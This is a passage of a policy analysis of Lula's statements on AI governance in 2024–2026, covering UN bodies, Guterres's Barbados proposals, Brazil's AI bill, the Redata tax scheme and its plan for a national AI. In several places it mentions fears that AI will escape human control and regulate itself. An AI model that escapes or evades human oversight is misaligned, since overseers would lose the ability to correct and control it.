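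Universal membership does offer information and contacts to governments that have little of either. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. A free report by scientists from many countries can help a small ministry decide whether to allow a foreign chatbot in its schools, even if the report never leads to any rules. The Dialogue also lets such governments find out who shares their problems. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the meeting as a direct response to growing inequalities of power and cites the choice of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs as a sign of this.

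### Guterres's call in Barbados

Guterres asked for much more at a summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, calling on member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can implement these measures. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to learn of serious incidents and near misses.

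His reasons were close to Lula's. He said power used to shift between countries but was now moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons". He admitted that the UN was "not adequately equipped" for this but insisted that it had the legitimacy to lead because the whole world has a place in it.

The Panel could supply some of the science for such a framework, but states would have to assign the independent evaluation of advanced models to people with access to them. Guterres would also soon lose whatever influence he had over states, because his term ends in December 2026, and they had not yet chosen a successor. Folha de S.Paulo's *Chefe da ONU pede acordo global para conter riscos da IA* (2026) described international regulation as little more than a distant dream while the United States and China compete for the lead. American technology executives had agreed in September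 to a voluntary safety code, and the newspaper thought US regulators were unlikely to step in.

Two other leaders at the summit proposed making AI companies accept conditions before they can sell. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that her government should be able to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and that this had to be "a condition of the sale". France's president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to accept a set of security principles before entering a market. A buyer can impose such terms without Washington's consent. Barbados is too small a customer to do so alone, but if many governments asked for the same tests, a company that refused would lose significant revenue. Even a voluntary UN standard would help by giving governments a common set of tests to ask for.

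On 30 November 2026, a week after the Bridgetown summit, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a smaller forum than the UN, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

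The content overlaps heavily with Guterres's list, and the main difference is which countries would take part. A G20 agreement would cover nearly all the leading developers, but the United States or China could block it, and most developing countries would have no seat of their own. Brazil would take part in either forum. If it holds to what Lula said in 2024, it should still prefer the UN, where the countries he claimed to speak for have their own seats.

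### A seat without a vote on rules

Lula asked in 2024 for intergovernmental governance "in which all States have a seat". The Dialogue meets the second part of that request because every member state may attend. All but 30 did in July 2026, though a poor country's ability to send someone to Geneva depends partly on who pays for the travel. The Panel does not give every state a seat. Its 40 members do not represent states, and 156 states have no national among them. Governments' control over the Panel is limited to appointing its members and deciding whether it continues.

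The term "intergovernmental" describes the Dialogue less well. Lula wanted governments to govern AI, but companies, universities and civil society groups take part in the Dialogue alongside ministers, and two ambassadors produce its outcome.

So far, neither body governs anything. The consultations planned for 2027 are the closest either comes to making a decision, and even if successful, they would only produce agreed priorities.

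The Panel has described to governments how people might lose control of AI, a risk Lula did not mention in either speech. It cannot do the same for the risks of AI in war, because the Assembly excluded war from the Panel's remit.

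## What Lula and Brazil have said and done on AI since the speech

In 2026 Lula made his case on AI at a summit in India, at the G7 and again at the General Assembly. In June he also raised the fear that people might lose control of the technology, which he had not mentioned in his 2024 and 2025 Assembly speeches. After winning re-election in October, he promised that Brazil would build its own AI.

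### New Delhi and the G7

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February, Lula argued that the UN should lead AI governance. The summit was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. A week before it, the General Assembly had appointed the Scientific Panel over American objections. According to ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance* (2026), Lula mentioned the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of the G7, and China's plan for an international organisation for AI cooperation, but said that "none of these forums can replace the universality of the United Nations".

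This is clearer than his 2025 sentence, since even a group of eleven governments can be multilateral. It is also weak evidence against the view that Brazil repeats Chinese policy on AI, because Lula treated Beijing's project and one from the G7 as equals and ranked both below the UN.

Lula again criticized the concentration of control, a complaint he had left out of his 2025 speech. He said a few conglomerates appropriate information produced by citizens, companies and governments without a fair economic return to the societies it came from. Lokmat Times' *President Lula highlights need for balanced AI Governance at India Summit* quotes him as calling control of algorithms and digital infrastructure by a few "not innovation but domination".

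The BRICS leaders had asked for payment when AI companies use copyrighted work. Lula's complaint in New Delhi covers far more, because most of the data that people and governments produce has no copyright owner. It is much harder to decide what a city's traffic records or a million people's chats are worth, and who should be paid for them, than it is for a song. In practice a government would probably have to collect the money as a tax, which it can do without a UN agreement.

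In June, Lula attended the G7 meeting in France, although Brazil is not a member. He again called for multilateral governance of AI and linked it to digital sovereignty, saying that countries should be able to choose their own path of technological development, according to Inversor Latam's *Lula pide la gobernanza multilateral de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). He had made the same link to the BRICS leaders in September 2025. The European governments at the G7 had reason to agree, because they also worry about depending on American cloud and AI companies.

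The word "conditions" implies more than a seat in meetings on AI, because a government can attend every one and still lack the engineers, computers and money to choose its own path. Lula's foreign-policy adviser Celso Amorim stressed the legal side of sovereignty that month. Brasil 247's *Celso Amorim defende regulação das big techs e alerta para riscos* (2026) reports that he said states cannot give up their capacity to regulate in the face of the platforms' power.

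### The "monster" of 25 June

Lula spoke about the risks of AI at a fertiliser plant in Três Lagoas, Mato Grosso do Sul, where the oil company Petrobras was restarting construction. *Lula alerta para risco da IA* (Emilio, 2026) reports his intuition that AI is a monster that will escape human knowledge and regulate itself. He said the day was not far off when AI would no longer need human beings, who would then be losing control of something they had created.

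Lula said that AI is a monster that "will escape" control ("vai fugir"). Jornal de Brasília's *Lula diz que IA é um monstro que vai fugir do controle* (2026) kept his verb, while the headline of Emilio's article uses "may escape" ("pode fugir"). Lula offered no evidence beyond intuition. Six days later, the Scientific Panel's report provided some evidence to support his worry, but it did not predict that people will lose control of AI.

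He then said he preferred dealing with human intelligence because an algorithm has no heart and does not hold out a hand to people in need. This worry is about what people become when they leave decisions and relationships to machines, and it would remain even if engineers completely solved the problem of controlling AI. News On AIR's *Brazil Advocates Human-Centric AI to Strengthen Social Cohesion and Democracy* (2026) reports that he had already asked in New Delhi for human beings to be at the centre of AI decisions.

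Lula was probably thinking aloud in front of a friendly crowd when he made the prediction. If he meant it literally, it is awkward for his policy. Giving every state a seat helps only if the states agree on measures such as compulsory testing or limits on the most dangerous systems, and no UN forum will govern AI if AI is going to regulate itself.

Many of Lula's listeners probably use AI chatbots. Emilio cites an Ipsos survey for Google in which 71% of Brazilian adults with internet access had used one, compared with 62% worldwide. By some measures, Brazil is the second or third largest user of ChatGPT, according to Jornal de Brasília. This widespread use gives the government some bargaining power with AI companies but also makes it harder to cut them off.

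### Lula and Trump in New York, September 2026

Lula opened the general debate again on 22 September 2026, twelve days before the first round of Brazil's presidential election. He spoke of indignation and said that the UN's credibility had never been so low. The English text in *President Lula's full speech at the 81st UN General Assembly* (Lula da Silva and Fox, 2026) refers to "the growing mismanagement of the superpower". The Portuguese text in Terra's *Confira o discurso de Lula na ONU na íntegra* (2026) has the plural "desmandos das superpotências" (abuses by the superpowers), so he was not accusing only the United States.

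He said the world was living through an unprecedented technological revolution with great risks and opportunities. *'Brasil não cabe no quintal de ninguém', declara Lula* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil, quotes him as saying that failing to regulate Big Tech and AI would be "uma omissão histórica imperdoável" (an unforgivable historic omission). He also said that "tecno-oligarcas" (techno-oligarchs) want neoliberalism without rules, a line that Brasil de Fato put in the headline of *Na ONU, Lula critica bets e escala 6×1* (2026).

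Lula's tone in these lines from 2026 is much sharper than in 2025, when he called for multilateral governance and cited the Global Digital Compact but blamed nobody. In 2026 he assigned blame and spoke with urgency, but he did not specify who should do the regulating. He also put Big Tech and AI together, whereas he had kept them apart in 2025. Joining them makes political sense because several of the same companies run the platforms and build the models. But a law on harmful posts and a rule for testing advanced models have little in common apart from the firms they would apply to.

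Lula wants the UN to lead on AI, even though he has told it that its credibility is at a record low. He put much of the blame on the Security Council, where five countries have a veto. The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, created the two AI bodies. But the lack of a veto helps little if the United States stays out.

Trump spoke immediately afterwards. According to Veja's *O que disse Trump na tribuna da ONU* (2026), he completely opposed the worldwide movement to curb AI and believed in a worldwide conspiracy, though a year earlier he had offered AI to help enforce the treaty banning biological weapons. *Lula x Trump* (Pizarro, 2026) lists AI regulation among the subjects on which the two presidents differed and notes that both were campaigning, Trump for the midterm elections.

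Trump was attacking people who want to slow AI down, whereas Lula's complaint is mainly about who owns it and who writes the rules. Brazil's government seems to want both strict rules and fast development.

Since 22 July, the United States had also charged an extra 25% duty on certain Brazilian goods under Section 301 of its trade act, and two days later it added a separate 12.5% duty over forced labour. Brazil's trade ministry calculated that the new duties applied to 23.1% of the country's exports to the United States, according to MercoPress' *Lula warns against foreign interference in Brazil's election at the UN Assembly* (2026). When Washington opened its Section 301 investigation of Brazil in July 2025, its complaints included Brazil's treatment of American digital companies.

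This gives Brazil a practical reason to want common rules, and Lula could cite it more often. The United States can easily use tariffs to punish one country that regulates American companies on its own, but punishing a hundred countries that adopt the same rule would cost it far more. The argument does not depend on the UN's moral authority and would work for any large group of countries that stayed united.

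### Rules, data centres and money at home

Brazil has also tried to write its own AI rules. The Senate passed a bill, PL 2338/2023, in December 2024, and a special committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, took it up in 2025.

The Senate's text sorts AI systems by risk, much as the European Union's AI Act does. It bans some uses, including social scoring by public authorities and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities to cause harm. For high-risk uses, such as hiring or selecting students, it requires an assessment of the system's effects and gives people a right to an explanation and to human review. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must do extra testing and documentation. The data protection authority coordinates enforcement, and fines can reach 50 million reais (roughly nine million dollars) or 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil.

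Before the vote, senators removed social-media algorithms from the high-risk list under pressure from the opposition. Those are the systems Lula complains about most, so even at home he could not get all the rules he wanted. The text also exempts systems used only for national defence, so it has the same gap on military AI as the Compact and the BRICS statement.

The week before his 2025 speech, Lula signed a tax scheme for data centres called Redata, which he mentioned in the speech. It suspended federal taxes on servers and other equipment for companies that used clean power, made at least a tenth of their capacity available to the Brazilian market, and invested the equivalent of 2% of the equipment's value in research in Brazil. The scheme was a provisional measure, which takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress approves it. Lokmat Times reported that Lula was still describing discussions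 among legislators about attracting data centres when he spoke in New Delhi.

The national AI plan is the largest of these policies. The government launched it in July 2024 with a budget of 23 billion reais, about four billion dollars, through 2028. Around 13.8 billion was for innovation in companies and 5.8 billion for research and infrastructure, including a supercomputer meant to rank among the world's five most powerful. Another 1.8 billion was for public services. Regulation and governance got about 100 million, less than half a percent of the total. The comparison is slightly unfair because regulation costs much less than computing infrastructure, but the plan is plainly for building and using AI.

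### "My own, Brazilian"

Lula narrowly won the runoff on 25 October, with 51.79% of the vote to 48.21% for Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son, according to *Бразилия разработает свой ИИ, заявил Лула да Силва* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. Lula told his supporters that Brazil would teach more mathematics and engineering because he did not want to depend on Chinese or American AI. He said he wanted to create "my own, Brazilian" AI and run data centres on the country's renewable energy.

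He named China here, which the BRICS leaders had avoided in their statement. Brazil objects to depending on any foreign power, even a friendly one whose companies release their models for free.

How independent Brazil can become depends on what Lula means by a Brazilian AI. Brazilian engineers could further train an open model on Portuguese texts, Brazilian law and hospital records. This would be useful and affordable, but the next version of the underlying model would still come from China or the United States. Training a model from scratch to match the leading ones would cost far more. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent over 300 billion dollars on capital projects in 2025, much of it for AI, which is more than seventy times the budget of the whole Brazilian plan. Brazil would need foreign advanced chips for either approach.

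### Is this inconsistent with a call for common rules?

Martins (2025), in *At UNGA, Lula Defends Democracy and Brazil's Efforts to Regulate Tech*, called the 2025 speech historic but judged that Lula had made a mistake on data centres. It is fair to press him on this, because data centres are the issue on which his government's actions differ most from his words about sovereignty.

A foreign-owned data centre uses Brazilian land, water and electricity, but its owner decides what runs on it. TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, chose the north-eastern state of Ceará for a very large one. If the owner is American, a 2018 US law can oblige it to hand over data even when the servers are in Brazil. The tax breaks also benefit some of the firms that Lula accuses of domination. In his defence, Brazilian inspectors and courts have authority over a data centre in Brazil but not over a server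 in Virginia. Reserving a tenth of the capacity for the local market also helps a little. Still, the scheme gives Brazil only slightly more control over AI, even though more of it will be hosted there.

Lula is asking other countries to accept common rules on AI while announcing that Brazil will join the race with a national AI system. These positions are compatible if the rules cover how to build AI safely, since Brazil could test its models and report accidents like everyone else. They would conflict if states discussed limits on who may build advanced systems, or how many, because a Brazil with its own developers would have something to lose. And if AI is a monster that will escape control, another country building one would not reduce the danger.

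Defenders of the policy can answer that a country needs some capacity before others will listen to it. Officials who have never worked with an advanced model find it difficult to judge a company's safety claims, and the Panel found that even most rich countries' governments are short of people with that experience. Brazil's nuclear history offers some support. It developed uranium enrichment in secret, announced its success in 1987, agreed with Argentina on mutual inspections in 1991, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1998. Having its own enrichment program put Brazil in a position to negotiate inspections. However, it also used that position to resist some of the rules, and has long refused the stricter inspections of the Additional Protocol, partly to protect its enrichment technology.

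This reply is a better defence of Brazil than of Lula's wider argument. He told the Assembly in 2024 that all states should have a seat, whatever they own. If a country also needs data centres, engineers and its own model before anyone listens, then perhaps twenty or thirty of the UN's 193 members could ever qualify, and a UN seat would give the rest little influence. Brazil could reduce this problem by sharing what it builds with the countries Lula claims to speak for, for instance by releasing its models openly to other Portuguese-speaking countries or giving its neighbours time on the supercomputer.

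On balance, the charge of inconsistency is weak when applied to training engineers and adapting models, but fairly strong when applied to tax breaks for foreign data centres. Brazil could reduce the problem by asking for more in return, such as access for public researchers or prompt reports of serious incidents.

### Has his concern moved?

Lula's statements after his June remark about loss of control still focused on inequality. In September he attacked techno-oligarchs, and in October he wanted independence from the two leading powers. In mid-November, at the summit of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in the Philippines, he said that the concentration of big technology companies threatened countries' sovereignty, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula diz que concentração das big techs ameaça soberania dos países* (2026). He again defended digital regulation there, aRede's *Lula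 critica big techs e impactos de guerras durante discurso na Ásia* (2026) reports. He seems to fear loss of control but not to have turned that fear into policy yet.

The published accounts of these occasions also contain no proposal for an institution with defined powers. Lula has become clearer about where governments should meet and which companies worry him than about what the meeting should be able to decide. António Guterres's call in Barbados was more specific.

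Brazilian analysts disagree about how much the speeches matter. In Brasil de Fato's *Discurso de Lula foi histórico e contundente em defesa da democracia* (2026), Gustavo Menon called the 2026 address historic and praised its firm criticism of the UN. The day before the address, Ricardo Leães argued in the same outlet's *Discurso de Lula na ONU não garante mudanças práticas* (2026) that direct action counts for more than a speech. He was talking about American pressure on Brazil, but his doubt applies at least as well to AI.

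Lula's speeches have probably had some effect on the wording of international statements, most clearly the BRICS statement. Their effect on companies is much harder to find. Brazil can influence companies directly through its own AI law, its tax breaks and its ministries' contracts for AI systems, without first needing the agreement of 192 other governments.
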